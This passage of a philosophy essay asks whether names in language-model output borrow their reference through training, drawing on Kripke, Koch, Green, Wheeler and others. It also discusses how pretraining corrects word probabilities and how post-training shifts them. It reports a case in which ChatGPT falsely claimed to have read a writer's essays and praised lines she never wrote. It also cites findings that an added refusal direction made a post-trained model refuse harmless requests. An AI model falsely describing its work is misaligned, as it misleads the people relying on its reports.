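The gradient on the score for "marched" is 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, and the gradient for "burrowed" is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2. With a step size of 1, the program subtracts each gradient from its score, so "marched" gains 0.2 and "burrowed" loses 0.2. The difference between the scores rises from about 0.85, the logarithm of 0.7/0.3, to about 1.25, which softmax converts into a probability of about 78% for "marched". A second update raises the probability to about 82% and a third to about 84%, with smaller steps as it approaches 90%.

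Suppose instead that the owner had blogged far more, so that "marched" followed only 20% of the time. The model starts from 70% as before, but the gradient on "marched" is now 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5. The difference between the scores drops by 1, from 0.85 to −0.15, and the probability of "marched" falls to about 46%. The two runs differ only in their text, which is why one ends at 78% and the other at 46%.

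In real training, the program changes weights rather than scores. A model uses the same weights in many contexts, so an update on a sentence about Napoleon may also change how the model continues sentences about Bonaparte, including ones that nobody has written yet. This is why training produces a disposition and not just a record of the corpus. Real steps also have to be much smaller, because the program sees one token at a time. If it saw "burrowed" first in the 90% corpus, a step of size 1 would lower the model's probability for "marched" from 70% to about 37%, further from the corpus share. With small steps, setbacks like this average out, because "marched" appears nine times as often.

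### Covariation and correction

The example contains two facts that are easy to confuse. The first is that the model would have ended up with a different probability if the text had been different. The second is that the model started with the wrong probability and something reduced the error.

*Covariation* is the counterfactual fact that, had source usage been different and the rest of the training the same, the model's usage would have differed to match. In the example, *q* is the share of "marched" in the corpus, and covariation holds to the extent that the model's final probability for "marched" would be close to *q* whatever *q* had been. After one update the match is poor, since 46% is far from 20%, but after many updates it is good. Researchers can test for covariation by altering the training text and retraining the model.

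*Correction* means reducing a departure from source usage because it is a departure. The first update cuts the departure from 20 percentage points to 12 in the 90% corpus, and from 50 points to 26 in the 20% corpus. The departures shrink because the program computes *p* − *q*, at least on average, and uses the result to decide how far to move the scores and in which direction. If the model had already matched the source, the average update would have been zero. An unlucky single update can make the departure worse, as "burrowed" did, so the run of training as a whole corrects the model's usage, even though some of its updates don't.

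Usage can covary with a source text even if nothing corrects departures from it. Suppose a programmer, instead of training a model, counts how often each word follows "Napoleon", divides by the total, and stores the results in a table. The table will contain 90% for one corpus and 20% for the other, so it covaries perfectly with source usage. But if a faulty disk later changes the stored 90% to 70%, the error will remain, because nothing compares the table with the text any more. Similarly, a photocopier would have printed a different page from a different original, but it can't correct a smudge.

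The same fault would do little harm to a model still in pretraining, because the next updates would push the probability back toward 90%. After pretraining, though, the model is in the same position as the table. Its output about Napoleon still depends on its source text, but if damage to its weights changed that output, the weights would stay damaged.

Zucchet and colleagues found that a model's predictions match its source text less closely where many different tokens could plausibly come next. They trained a small model on text they had generated from the word statistics of a story corpus, so they knew exactly how often each word should follow any two others. Among word pairs that appeared equally often in training, the model did worse on those with more possible successors, typically by giving some probability to words that never followed. They give several reasons for this, including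 that training supplies only one sampled token at a time. When they trained on the true next-word probabilities instead, the model improved on the ambiguous contexts and hardly changed on the others.

They found the same pattern in OLMo-2, a family of openly available models, by comparing a model with one billion weights to one with thirteen billion. This part of the evidence is weaker because nobody knows the true distribution of natural text, so they used the larger model in its place. They expect the problem to shrink in larger models but never disappear completely.

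This limits covariation, but it bears less directly on names than it might seem. "Ambiguity" in their sense is how widely probability is spread over tokens, whatever the reason. "Napoleon" may be followed by "marched", "invaded", "retreated" or many other verbs that all concern the emperor. A model could misjudge how often each verb follows the name without confusing the emperor with an aardvark. By their measure, a 90 to 10 split between two words counts as only about 1.4 equally likely continuations, which is almost no ambiguity.

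### Where correction can happen

Pretraining constantly corrects the model, but it is hard to say that the model corrects itself. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a separate program compares them with the token that came next and adjusts the weights. A pupil would be in a similar position if his teacher could reach into his memory every night and change whatever had led him to misuse a word. He would come to use words as the teacher did without ever correcting a mistake himself.

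It seems fair to describe the network and the training program during pretraining as one learning system that corrects itself, just as a child's brain includes whatever mechanisms adjust its connections. But developers deploy only the network, so the system that later writes about Napoleon lacks the part that made the comparisons.

During a conversation, a model's weights usually stay fixed while the text it works from changes. Suppose a chatbot discussing French history writes that Napoleon burrowed under a fence, and the user objects. The objection becomes part of the context. People in the training text often revise their statements after such objections, so a revised statement becomes more probable. No outside program has altered the model, so if this is correction, the model is correcting itself with the user's help. But the change may not happen because the earlier use departed from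 source usage. If the chatbot would back down just as readily after a mistaken objection to a correct use of the name, it is following the user and will sometimes move away from its sources.

Users can also introduce names. Koch allows that a chatbot might pick up a name this way, but he points out that most chatbots don't add what users type to their training data, so any reference the name acquired would last only as long as the chat. The experiments on OLMo-2 suggest one way models follow such names. The two models agreed closely on some contexts of a kind that is rare in training text, and in those contexts the model could copy from earlier in the same passage. So within a conversation, a model can follow a use that wasn't in its training data, without any change to its weights.

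New text can also reach the model after its initial training. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and went back to Astana in 2022, so a model whose training text ended in 2021 would tend to use the wrong name. Its developers could train it further on recent text that they choose, and the training program would correct it again. Or they could leave the weights alone and use *retrieval*, which connects the model to a search system that inserts relevant documents into its context.

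Retrieval might count as self-correction, depending on what triggers the search. If the system looks up documents for every question, the correction comes from the developers' design, and the same searches would run for a model that made no mistakes. Some models can also request a search while writing an answer. If a model does so because its own use of a name is doubtful, and then changes that use to fit what it finds, this is very close to what Luke would do if he began to wonder whether he had the right Peano. Whether a model's requests depend on its own errors in this way is an empirical question, and the fact that it searches isn't enough to answer it.

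Documents from 2025 would bring the model's use of "Astana" into line with current usage but away from the text it learned from, so strictly speaking they would not correct it toward source usage. The distinction hardly ever matters for human speakers, who keep hearing the name from other people as its use changes, but it matters for a model because its source text stops at a particular date.

### What changes when the text changes

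The difference *p* − *q* does not depend on whether a sentence is true. If many people write that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, a model trained on their text will learn to continue sentences about Einstein that way, except where other text or the surrounding context favors a different continuation. The model follows the pattern of which words occur together across the whole corpus, including the mistakes.

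This alone doesn't prevent borrowing a reference, since Luke borrowed one with a single false belief. But people can follow others' use of a name without following their opinions. A historian of physics may use "Einstein" to refer to the same man as everyone else while rejecting half of what they say about him. Pretraining doesn't separate usage from opinion, since the model learns both as facts about which tokens come next.

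The Napoleon arithmetic shows that covariation in a single context can't distinguish a change of referent from a change of description. Moving from the 90% corpus to the 20% corpus changed what the name usually stood for, from an emperor to an aardvark. The same numbers can arise when the name still stands for the emperor and only what people say about him changes. Suppose the context is "At Waterloo, Napoleon", the two possible next words are "lost" and "won", and 90% of writers say he lost. If a forged history had fooled nearly all of them, so that only 20% said he lost, the corpus would have shifted just as much. Starting from a 70% probability of "lost", one update gives 78% in the first case and 46% in the second, exactly as before.

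Looking at more of the corpus helps distinguish a change of description from a change of referent. People taken in by the forged history would still write that Napoleon was born in Corsica and married Josephine. If the name had passed to the aardvark, these sentences would have disappeared too, or appeared under another name, such as "Bonaparte". A change of description tends to be local, while a change of referent tends to move a whole cluster of sentences at once. A model that has learned the corpus well would reproduce either pattern, so learning from tokens doesn't by itself prevent it from capturing the difference.

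Kripke's Gödel case shows why this evidence can't be conclusive. If Gödel stole his proof from Schmidt, much of what people write about him is false. The same text, word for word, could have been true statements about an honest man called Gödel. The two cases differ in whom the writers got the name from, and whom those people got it from. A model's training text is a result of that history but records only part of it. Tracing a model's outputs to particular training documents may recover more of the record, but it can't go back beyond the documents.

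Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same syntax as English but a very different interpretation. If their text had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as a model trained on ours. They use the example against Lederman and Mahowald, who hold that a model's outputs are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. It also shows that the model's usage covaries with the words people write, and with what those words refer to only insofar as that affects which words people write.

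In practice, a change in what a name refers to nearly always changes the text a model is trained on, since people who used "Napoleon" for a different thing would write different sentences. If the text stayed the same, the model's weights would too, so nobody could read the referent off the weights alone. Human borrowers face the same limit. If the writer of the article Luke read had used "Peano" for somebody else, in exactly the same words, the article would have had the same effect on Luke. On Kripke's picture, he would have referred to that other man without being able to tell. So this limit doesn't prevent the model from borrowing references unless it also prevents Luke from doing so.

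### How post-training moves the target

Developers begin post-training with a model that follows its corpus fairly well, and then change the training target. Instruction training uses much the same loss as before, but on a far smaller set of questions and answers that the developers have chosen. Learning from human feedback often has no text to match. People compare the model's responses, and the developers train it to produce more of the kind that people prefer. Neither procedure compares the model's usage with the original corpus.

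The same arithmetic can also move a model away from its source. Suppose the model has reached 90% for "marched", and its developers now train it on examples in which the share is 20%. The gradient is 0.9 − 0.2, and a single update of the same size as before takes the model down to about 69%. Each update moves the model closer to whatever text it is being trained on at the time. If the developers continued this training, and did the same after every pretraining run regardless of the corpus, pretraining would still have corrected the model toward the corpus, but the finished model's usage would no longer vary with it.

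Koch concedes in a footnote that developers could train a system to deviate from human usage. He replies that they don't, and that pretraining guarantees the continuity he needs. "Guarantees" seems too strong, because later stages of training could undo the results of pretraining. How much they do undo is an empirical question.

Post-training shifts word choice. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two versions of Meta's Llama. The base version has only been pretrained, while the Instruct version has also had post-training. Earlier studies had identified words that language models use more often than people do. Almost all of these words (28) were more frequent in Instruct's output than in the base model's. In an experiment, human evaluators also favoured such words, which suggests that learning from human feedback is at least partly responsible.

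A word can become more frequent without changing its meaning, so this is not evidence that post-training alters reference. It does show that the finished model doesn't match the proportions in its corpus. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* raises the possibility that the overuse is ordinary language change between generations, sped up as younger people's preferences spread through the models. If so, post-training has moved the model from the usage of the people who wrote its corpus to that of another group of speakers, the people who evaluated its responses.

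Factual recall seems to change much less. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights. They gave a model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and recorded its internal states. Then they gave it a matching false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and swapped in the recorded states one at a time to see which ones moved its answer from "false" toward "true". The places where this worked presumably carry the model's information about the city. In Llama they were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of 0.98 or more on every set of statements.

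They then swapped internal states between the two versions. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed, so post-training had apparently kept the old representations and added new ones. Post-training also preserved the internal difference between true and false statements. A simple classifier trained on the base model's states distinguished them in the post-trained model about as accurately as one trained on the post-trained model itself.

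Du and colleagues got a different result for refusal when they looked for a direction in each model's internal states that makes it decline a request. Adding the Instruct model's direction to the Instruct model made it refuse every harmless request in their test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Post-training seems to have had a much larger effect on when the model answers than on what it says about Paris.

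This is fairly good evidence, though indirect, that usage survives post-training. The tests concern whether statements are true, and a model could hardly do well on statements about Paris if it had come to use "Paris" for something else. But they cover only simple statements about familiar things, and fairly small models. Post-training on unusual text may well also make a model follow that text less faithfully, since Zucchet and colleagues expect the difficulty with ambiguous contexts to be especially relevant when the new text differs a lot from the pretraining text.

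Developers sometimes give an existing name a new bearer on purpose. Anthropic named its chatbot Claude, which in text from before the chatbot's release is mostly a name for people, such as Claude Monet. When asked who it is, the chatbot says it is Claude, and it can still discuss the painter. The model learned the older uses of the name in pretraining, and its developers added the new one.

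## The argument that training can stand in for the intention

Pretraining makes a model's use of a name depend on, and mostly match, how the name is used in the training text. Koch argues that this is enough for names in the model's output to refer to the same things as in that text. He assumes that current models have no mental states and therefore no intentions. He thinks anyone who doubts this should find his conclusion even easier to accept, because a model with a mind would be more likely to refer.

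His conclusion is about semantic reference, or what the words stand for. He doesn't argue that a model can itself mean to pick somebody out, which would be speaker's reference. He does have some sympathy for the idea that a model always speaker-refers to whatever its words semantically refer to.

### From training text to reference

The argument runs as follows:

1. To borrow a name's reference, a speaker or system needs something that secures continuity between other people's past uses of the name and its own future ones.
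2. In humans, an intention to use the name as those people do typically secures this continuity.
3. Developers build language models to pick up words and apply them in just the same way as the training text does.
4. So a model's design secures continuity between the uses in its training text and its own.
5. So the names in its output keep the reference they have in that text.

Premise 2 explains why Kripke, who was writing about people, mentioned an intention when (on this reading) he needed only continuity. The conclusion would follow without that premise, but it does depend on two unlisted assumptions. The names in the training text must refer, which neither side disputes, and nothing may later break the continuity. Koch holds that an established user of a name keeps its reference unless she forms an intention to use it differently. On that view, a system that can't form intentions can't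 break the continuity in this way.

This makes his assumption about minds more important than he suggests. If models could form intentions, they would have another way to borrow a reference, but they could also lose one by intending to use "Napoleon" for an aardvark. Koch would then have to show that they don't usually do this, whereas his assumption now lets him rule it out in advance.

Koch credits the continuity to the "design architecture" of language models, which is slightly misleading. The same architecture can learn from protein sequences, so a model's tie to anyone's use of "Peano" comes from its training on human text, not from its architecture. Koch accepts that developers could train a system to depart from human usage, so premise 3 has to be a claim about what developers actually do, and it could become false.

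If the argument works, a model could borrow the reference of a large part of our vocabulary, not only of proper names such as "Peano". Kripke thought that words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger", pass from speaker to speaker in the same way as names. Koch extends this to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is of the same type as certain samples. These may include words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard".

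### "In just the same way"

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that the names in a model's output refer, but he thinks premise 3 is dubious. One reason is that models learn by representing pieces of words as points in a mathematical space, based on how often those pieces occur together, and people don't appear to do this. His other reason is that models don't do everything with words that people do. Someone whose words ended up in the training text may have been looking at a beach ball when she called it red, but a model can't see the ball. Other passages record apologies and warnings, and Koch himself doesn't credit models with the sophistication to make either.

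Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he claimed people build models to imitate human usage as closely as possible, not that the mechanisms were the same. A machine can imitate usage by very different means. A speaker also doesn't need to perceive what a name refers to, since the causal picture exists partly to explain how people can refer to things they couldn't recognize. And someone who could not apologize or issue warnings could still use names to refer.

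This answers both objections, but it leaves the meaning of "in just the same way" unclear. If it means that the model's words stand for the same things as the words in the text, premise 3 already contains the conclusion. If it means that the model puts the same words in the same places, the premise is close to what pretraining aims at, but the rest of the argument needs more support. Words can occur in the same places and stand for different things, as in the example of English and English*, so the pattern of a model's usage can't determine whose meanings its words have.

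Koch's best answer is probably that the model has our meanings because it learned from our text. But then the causal history determines the reference, and the match in usage shows only that the model still belongs to the practice it learned from. Premise 4 should be that training connects a model's uses to earlier ones and keeps the two close enough to count as the same practice.

This weaker version also avoids a factual problem. Koch writes that developers design and fine-tune models to imitate human language as closely as possible, but much of post-training aims at responses that people prefer, and it moved the Llama models' choice of words away from their corpus. Green asks whether "largely the same way" would be enough for the argument and answers only "perhaps". It very likely would be, since Luke still refers to Peano even though his use of "Peano" doesn't closely match a mathematician's.

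Green separately objects to the idea that an established speaker only needs to have no conflicting intention. Suppose a woman has mentioned Barack Obama several times today. If we asked whether she intended to refer to a particular person, she would presumably say yes. If she said she had no intention of referring to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had been talking about Obama, although she would still meet Koch's condition. Green concludes that a speaker must intend to use the name the way the person she got it from used it, but that this intention may be implicit.

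His example gives some reason to think that human speakers always have such an intention. It is weaker evidence that they need one, because her answer might make us doubt that she had been using the name at all, rather than, say, testing a microphone. We also can't take a chatbot's answer to the same question as a report of its intentions, so we can't use the example to decide what to think about a system that has none.

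### Repetition and deference

Mallory, who treats the meaning of chatbots' output as a useful fiction, objects to premise 1. He writes, in a sentence Koch quotes, that whatever causal chain connects a bot's output to its corpus is "not secured by intentional repetitions on the part of the machine". Koch can accept this, since he assumes that models have no intentions, but he denies that the chain needs intentional repetitions.

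Photocopies give some support to Koch, because a copier can repeat a name by accident without changing whose name it is. Similarly, someone who mutters "Peano owes me money" in his sleep probably doesn't intend anything by it, but it is natural to say that the name he muttered was Peano's. A cough that happens to sound like "Peano" isn't a use of the name, because it doesn't come from an ability acquired by learning the name, as the mutter does. Devitt's account distinguishes the two cases in the same way, since it requires later uses to come from an ability with the right causal history. Not everyone will agree that a sleep-talker refers to anyone, but his words seem to be about Peano in a way that the cough isn't.

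However, the sleeper learned the name while he was awake, and he may have intended to defer then. His case shows that someone can later use a name without an intention to defer, but not that he can borrow it without one. Models differ most from people in how they borrow words, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye direct their objection there. They attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen a principle they call *Weak Deference*, according to which a use of an expression has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the expression by interacting with a linguistic community that has a history of using it with that extension (the set of things it applies to). A model would easily meet this condition, because it acquires its words from text that such a community wrote.

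Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that acquiring a word from a community is not the same as deferring to that community. They accept that a speaker can refer to something she knows nothing about. But she can also intend to refer to it, so reference without knowledge doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary. They read Kripke as holding that a speaker defers only if she intends to, and that otherwise her word gets a new reference or none at all.

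The aardvark case shows that Weak Deference is too weak as it stands. The owner acquired "Napoleon" by interacting with people who use it for the emperor, so the principle implies that he refers to the emperor when he calls his pet. A defender could reply that the pet's name is a different expression with the same spelling. But something must make it a different expression, and the obvious explanation is that the owner decided to use the word for something else, in which case the speaker's intentions matter after all.

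Koch doesn't need Weak Deference, because premise 1 requires more than acquisition. Nothing secures continuity between other people's use of "Napoleon" and the owner's, so on Koch's account the owner doesn't borrow the name's reference. To refute Koch, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to show that only an intention can secure continuity, and the aardvark example doesn't show this. The owner's intention conflicts with other people's use of the name, while a model, on Koch's assumption, intends neither to follow their use nor to depart from it. Kripke's example shows that a conflicting intention prevents borrowing, but not that merely lacking an intention does, so the "none at all" part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim has the least support from him. Their arguments from ambiguous words, which concern how anything except an intention could determine which meaning a word has, support that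 part better.

### The designers' intentions

Even if reference requires an intention, the intention might not have to be the model's. Wheeler argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that the designers' intentions give the model's output meaning. He agrees with Koch's conclusion but disagrees about how a model comes to refer.

Wheeler denies that training makes a model part of a chain of use. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books. The count would use sentences by Kant and A. J. Ayer as data, and what either of them meant wouldn't affect it. Similarly, he says, training uses text only as evidence about which words follow which.

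The comparison describes the procedure well, but it doesn't prove that the chain is broken. A count of "and" discards nearly everything about the books, while a trained model can go on using "Kant" much as their authors did. Wheeler also relies on ChatGPT's account of itself, which he says explicitly rejects Koch's description. He acknowledges that a chatbot can't inspect its own workings, but argues that its account is reliable because it repeats public documentation. Still, the exchanges he prints mostly describe tokens and statistical patterns, which Koch could accept. In one, the chatbot even wrote that a model preserves "the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers", which is close to Koch's view. These exchanges are therefore poor evidence against it.

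Wheeler's own account starts with a simpler machine, a thermostat whose display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F." The thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth because its makers designed it to display truths and it is working as they intended. Wheeler borrows the term *proper function* from the philosopher Ruth Millikan for what something is supposed to do. He says designers gave language models the proper function of producing true sentences that are relevant to people's questions.

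Wheeler also gives an example with names. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, where each gets automatic messages from Bank of America. A message addressed to "SAMUEL" refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. Wheeler attributes this to an intention that the bank and its customers share, which persists without anyone having to think about it.

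It is harder to explain by designers' intentions whom a language model refers to with a name like "Peano". The bank's program can tell the Samuels apart because each of them filled in a form, and the program takes the name from that record. The people who built a language model may never have heard of Peano, and no record in the model assigns his name to him. They intended the model's sentences to be true, but this general intention doesn't determine whom any particular sentence is about. Wheeler seems to agree that the text the model learned from must help determine this. He imagines a duplicate of a language model that came into existence by chance, like Swampman, the exact copy of Davidson that lightning creates in Davidson's thought experiment. He says the duplicate would not be stating truths, because it had never learned from text that people wrote intentionally.

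Wheeler adds that a model treats names roughly as Searle thought people do, as standing for whatever fits a detailed set of descriptions. This would be a problem, because Kripke's examples of ignorance and error would then apply to the model too. If Schmidt really proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and the descriptions the model associates with "Gödel" fit Schmidt best, the model's word would refer to Schmidt while ours referred to Gödel. Wheeler could avoid this by letting the origins of the text determine whom the name refers to, but that would bring back something very like a chain of use.

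### Kripke without the psychology

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, propose to restate Kripke's picture so that it no longer mentions human psychology. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that gives a woman named Lucie a credit score so low that her bank refuses her a mortgage. They ask why its output means that she is a high risk. They admit that Kripke's account doesn't apply as it stands, because SmartCredit never pointed at anything or named it, and has no intention to use a term as its sources did.

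They treat Kripke's account as a description of how humans happen to do something that other systems could do differently, rather than concluding that the output is meaningless. They call their method *anthropocentric abstraction*, which means describing the human case in terms general enough to cover other systems while keeping what was important about it. Kripke's baptism becomes *anchoring*. People label past loan applicants as high or low risk, and a program scores SmartCredit on how well it matches the labels. This process anchors SmartCredit's output to the property of being high risk.

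Many details remain open. Suppose Pat, who labels the cases, wrongly marks three people out of thousands as high risk. One version of the theory ties SmartCredit's output to the property that the cases labelled high risk actually share, which might have to be something odd, such as being either high risk or one of those three people. Another version ties it to the property Pat intended to mark. That gives the expected answer, but it again depends on a human intention, this time Pat's.

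The scoring rule may matter too. If a system gives a true high-risk case a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score but by 50% under log-loss, which is used to pretrain language models. Cappelen and Dever suppose that a version of the theory that measures SmartCredit's fit to the labels by the Brier score could therefore assign it slightly different properties than a version that uses log-loss. To choose between versions, they adapt an idea of Timothy Williamson's and prefer the one that would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge.

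Cappelen and Dever restate the baptism in some detail, but do much less to restate the intention condition on borrowing. They are optimistic that it can be restated, and list cases that a full theory would have to decide. In one, engineers have a network that recognizes Pacific black ducks and want one that recognizes eiders. They adjust its weights using a description of the eider's colouring instead of retraining it on photographs. The new network works well, but whether its reports are about eiders depends on whether this kind of adjustment preserves reference. In another case, a cancer detector keeps revising its categories after training. It might become better than doctors at finding cancer, discover a medically more useful category, or start tracking something of no interest. Cappelen and Dever suspect that many such questions have no answer yet, and that people will settle them by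 deciding how to talk about these systems.

Koch applies their method to rivals of Kripke's picture. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it, where "information" means something like beliefs. For a model, Koch suggests replacing these beliefs with data about which words surround the name. Since those data come from people's writing, a name the model uses would refer to the dominant source of the writers' information.

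The three views are easier to tell apart in a case where the designers' purposes change but the training doesn't. A model that predicts text well can also help to store it in less space. Suppose a company gives a model the same training as an ordinary pretrained model, but only to compress its archives, and doesn't care whether the model ever produces a true sentence. An employee then uses it to generate text, and it writes that Peano was born in Italy.

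On Wheeler's view, it is doubtful that this sentence says anything about Peano, because nobody designed the system to state truths. On Cappelen and Dever's approach, the answer would depend on what readers could learn from the output, and they could learn as much from it as from any other model's. Koch's answer depends on what he means by "design". In his reply to Green, he writes of what the inventors of models built them to do. If he means the inventors' purposes, he should agree with Wheeler about the compression model. If he means the training process, the name refers to Peano whatever the company wanted. The second reading fits his argument better, because premise 1 only requires that something secure the continuity, and training can do that even if the company has other aims.

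### What continuity leaves out

Koch says that a model's design serves the function that the intention to defer serves in people. A photocopier meets premises 3 and 4 at least as well as a language model does, since its makers built it to reproduce words exactly. Koch's inference from continuity to reference also gives the right result for the photocopier. But a photocopier passes on a sentence that somebody else wrote, while a model writes new ones. If a model writes that Peano would have enjoyed a certain film, and no such sentence was in its training text, we need to explain why the sentence is about Peano.

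When the bank's program emails a customer, nobody wrote that particular message or had that customer in mind, yet the name in it still refers to the customer. So a name can keep its reference in a new sentence. But an employee wrote the template and meant its blank to hold a customer's name. A model has no such template, so whatever connects the name in its new sentence to Peano must come from training.

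In these cases, training can plausibly link a model's use of a name to earlier use, as the intention does. A model's disposition to use "Peano" extends to sentences that nobody has written, and it would have been different if the people who wrote its training text had used the name for someone else. So the link isn't accidental, unlike the resemblance between the ants' trail and a sentence. Training also allows for ignorance and error, because continuity doesn't depend on the model having true beliefs about Peano, or any beliefs.

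Continuity does less to select a practice. If a corpus mentions several people named Peano, a model's use of "Peano" is continuous with the use of that name for each of them, and premise 4 doesn't determine which of these uses a given sentence continues.

An intention differs most from a match in usage when usage goes wrong. If Luke absent-mindedly writes "Peano" when discussing Frege, he still has a general intention to use the name as others do, and by that standard he has made a mistake. Koch says that developers can build a system so that departures like the aardvark owner's cannot occur. But if only the match in usage keeps a model within the practice, the match is gone as soon as the model writes "Peano" for Frege, and it is unclear why this is a mistake in using Peano's name and not simply a different use. Koch could appeal to what the designers wanted, but this would make his view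 much more like Wheeler's.

In his reply to Green, Koch gives another argument for letting design replace the intention. He writes that people's intention matters because they are free agents, so it is up to them whether they continue a practice. Models are not free agents, and their designers have made them continue the practices in their training data.

That is a good reason not to demand the intention from something that can't leave. But it means that the design makes the intention's job of allowing exit unnecessary rather than doing that job. Koch can accept this, since he wants to show only that a model's names refer, and a substitute for the intention need not do all five of its jobs. Linking and selecting matter most for his conclusion. Whether a model can misuse a name is a separate question, which continuity alone doesn't answer.

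### Doing without a substitute

Some philosophers think nothing needs to replace the intention. Green's own account relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, which is roughly the act of uttering words as words of a language with a grammar. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means, while being sensitive to its structure as a noun and a verb. His words would still have their usual meaning, and "mbwa" would refer to dogs. Dust that settled on the floor in the shape of the same letters would contain no words, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words, including names, have their ordinary meanings.

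Koch objects that Austin required a speaker to utter words *as* belonging to a language, which Koch takes to involve an intention. In an example he borrows from Searle, an American soldier captured by Italians tries to pass for a German by reciting a line of German poetry that he doesn't understand. The soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends to produce a German sentence. Koch argues that if models have no intentions, they can't perform phatic acts.

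But Koch rejects this kind of objection when Mallory raises it against him. Koch replaced Kripke's intention with a feature of the model's design that serves the same purpose. Green could say that training on English likewise makes a model's sentences English, without the model intending them to be. If design can replace Kripke's intention, Koch needs to explain why it can't replace this one too.

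His other objection is stronger. Suppose a competent English speaker makes up the name "Buguhajorishka", and somebody unknown to the speaker really has that name. The speaker is sensitive to grammar and uses the word as a name, but surely doesn't refer to that person. Grammar doesn't connect a name with one bearer rather than another, so Green's account still needs something like a chain of use.

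Jessica Pepp also holds that a language model's words can refer without intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think an adequate theory of human language already covers chatbots, so there is no need to rethink what intentions are or to replace them. They base their account on social conventions and the mechanics of language production, and point out that even people's words can differ from what they had in mind.

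Stone and Stojnić's main example is a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT which of her essays to send to a literary agent. The chatbot claimed to have read every word of them and praised lines she had never written. People call such output false or fabricated, and Stone and Stojnić argue that these criticisms make sense only if the sentences have their ordinary meanings, since "I am actually reading them" can't be false if it doesn't mean anything.

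This describes well how people respond to chatbots, but it doesn't refute the sceptics. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the output seems meaningful and that people can learn true things from it. They could say that readers interpret the sentences and judge them by that interpretation, so a fabricated quotation would be false as people read it. An appeal to convention also leaves part of Koch's problem unsolved. English convention connects "Peano" with Peano, but it also connects "Napoleon" with the emperor, and the aardvark's owner can still use that name for his pet. Even on a conventional account, something must determine whether a particular use of a name falls under the convention.

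## Whether following usage creates a standard of correct use

Someone who intends to use "Peano" as other people do can fail by her own standard. If she prints the name under a photograph of Frege, she has not done what she intended, and she will want to change the caption when she finds out. It is much less clear that a trained disposition to follow usage could create such a standard.

A disposition to follow other people's usage doesn't by itself create a standard of correct use. Two friends on a walk tend to fall into step. If one had walked more slowly, the other would have too, so their steps covary. When they drift out of step, they usually correct it. Yet a friend who is out of step for a few yards hasn't made a mistake, as a soldier on parade would have. Pretraining also involves covariation and correction, but these leave open whether it sets a standard, as a parade does.

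### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke presents an argument, inspired by Wittgenstein's later work, against explaining meaning by dispositions. Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 in every other case. Every sum she had done before fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic says that if she wants to go on using the word as she always has, she should answer 5. The suggestion is crazy, but Kripke asks which fact about her makes it false.

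The obvious candidate for what makes a speaker mean addition by "plus" is her disposition, since even when she had added only small numbers, she would have said 125 if asked for 68 + 57. Kripke gives three reasons why her meaning can't consist in that. First, her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum, although "plus" has a correct answer for them too. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, and she means whatever function fits her answers, then she means some odd function that makes them all right, and she can't add badly. Third, her dispositions concern what she will say, not what she should say. If she meant addition, 125 is the answer that is faithful to what she meant, even if she is tired and says 115.

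### Which objections reach a borrowed name

The objection from finitude loses most of its force for borrowed names. Whoever means plus must somehow have settled the answers to sums that nobody has done, but Luke's dispositions don't have to cover every possible use of "Peano" to fix its reference, because the name had a bearer before he read the article. The sceptic can still ask what fixed the reference for everyone else. He can suggest that people have always used "Napoleon" for the emperor in sentences written before 2030 and for an aardvark in all later ones. But that is a problem for reference in general, and it is no worse for a borrower than for the people he borrows from.

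Mistakes are also less of a problem, because we don't need to infer the standard for "Peano" from Luke's own behaviour. But a smaller version of the objection remains. Suppose a model uses "Peano" for Peano 95% of the time and for a colleague of his the rest of the time. It may be following its sources imperfectly, or it may be perfectly following a pattern of its own in which the name refers to both men. Covariation supports the first description for the 95%, since those uses would have changed if the sources had used the name for someone else. It provides little evidence about the other 5%.

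Kripke's point about what a speaker should say applies here in full, as the walking friends show. But it would be unfair to apply it only to trained dispositions. The sceptic could also challenge the intention to defer, since everything a speaker has thought or done about following other people is compatible with an intention to follow them only until 2030. *Naming and Necessity* took the intention as given, and anyone who uses Kripke's later book against trained dispositions while keeping the intention has to explain why the sceptic's argument doesn't also apply to the intention. A fair comparison would be to grant that intentions set standards and ask whether anything else can.

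The strength of "should" also matters. Anandi Hattiangadi, who with Schoubye denies that models' outputs mean anything, argued in *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007) that meaning supplies standards of correctness without obliging anyone to do anything. This weaker notion seems sufficient here. If a name refers to Peano, applying it to Frege is incorrect, whatever anyone's duties are. However, that use must first count as a use of Peano's name, and any reply to Kripke that defends trained dispositions must at least explain why it does.

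### Ideal conditions and simpler dispositions

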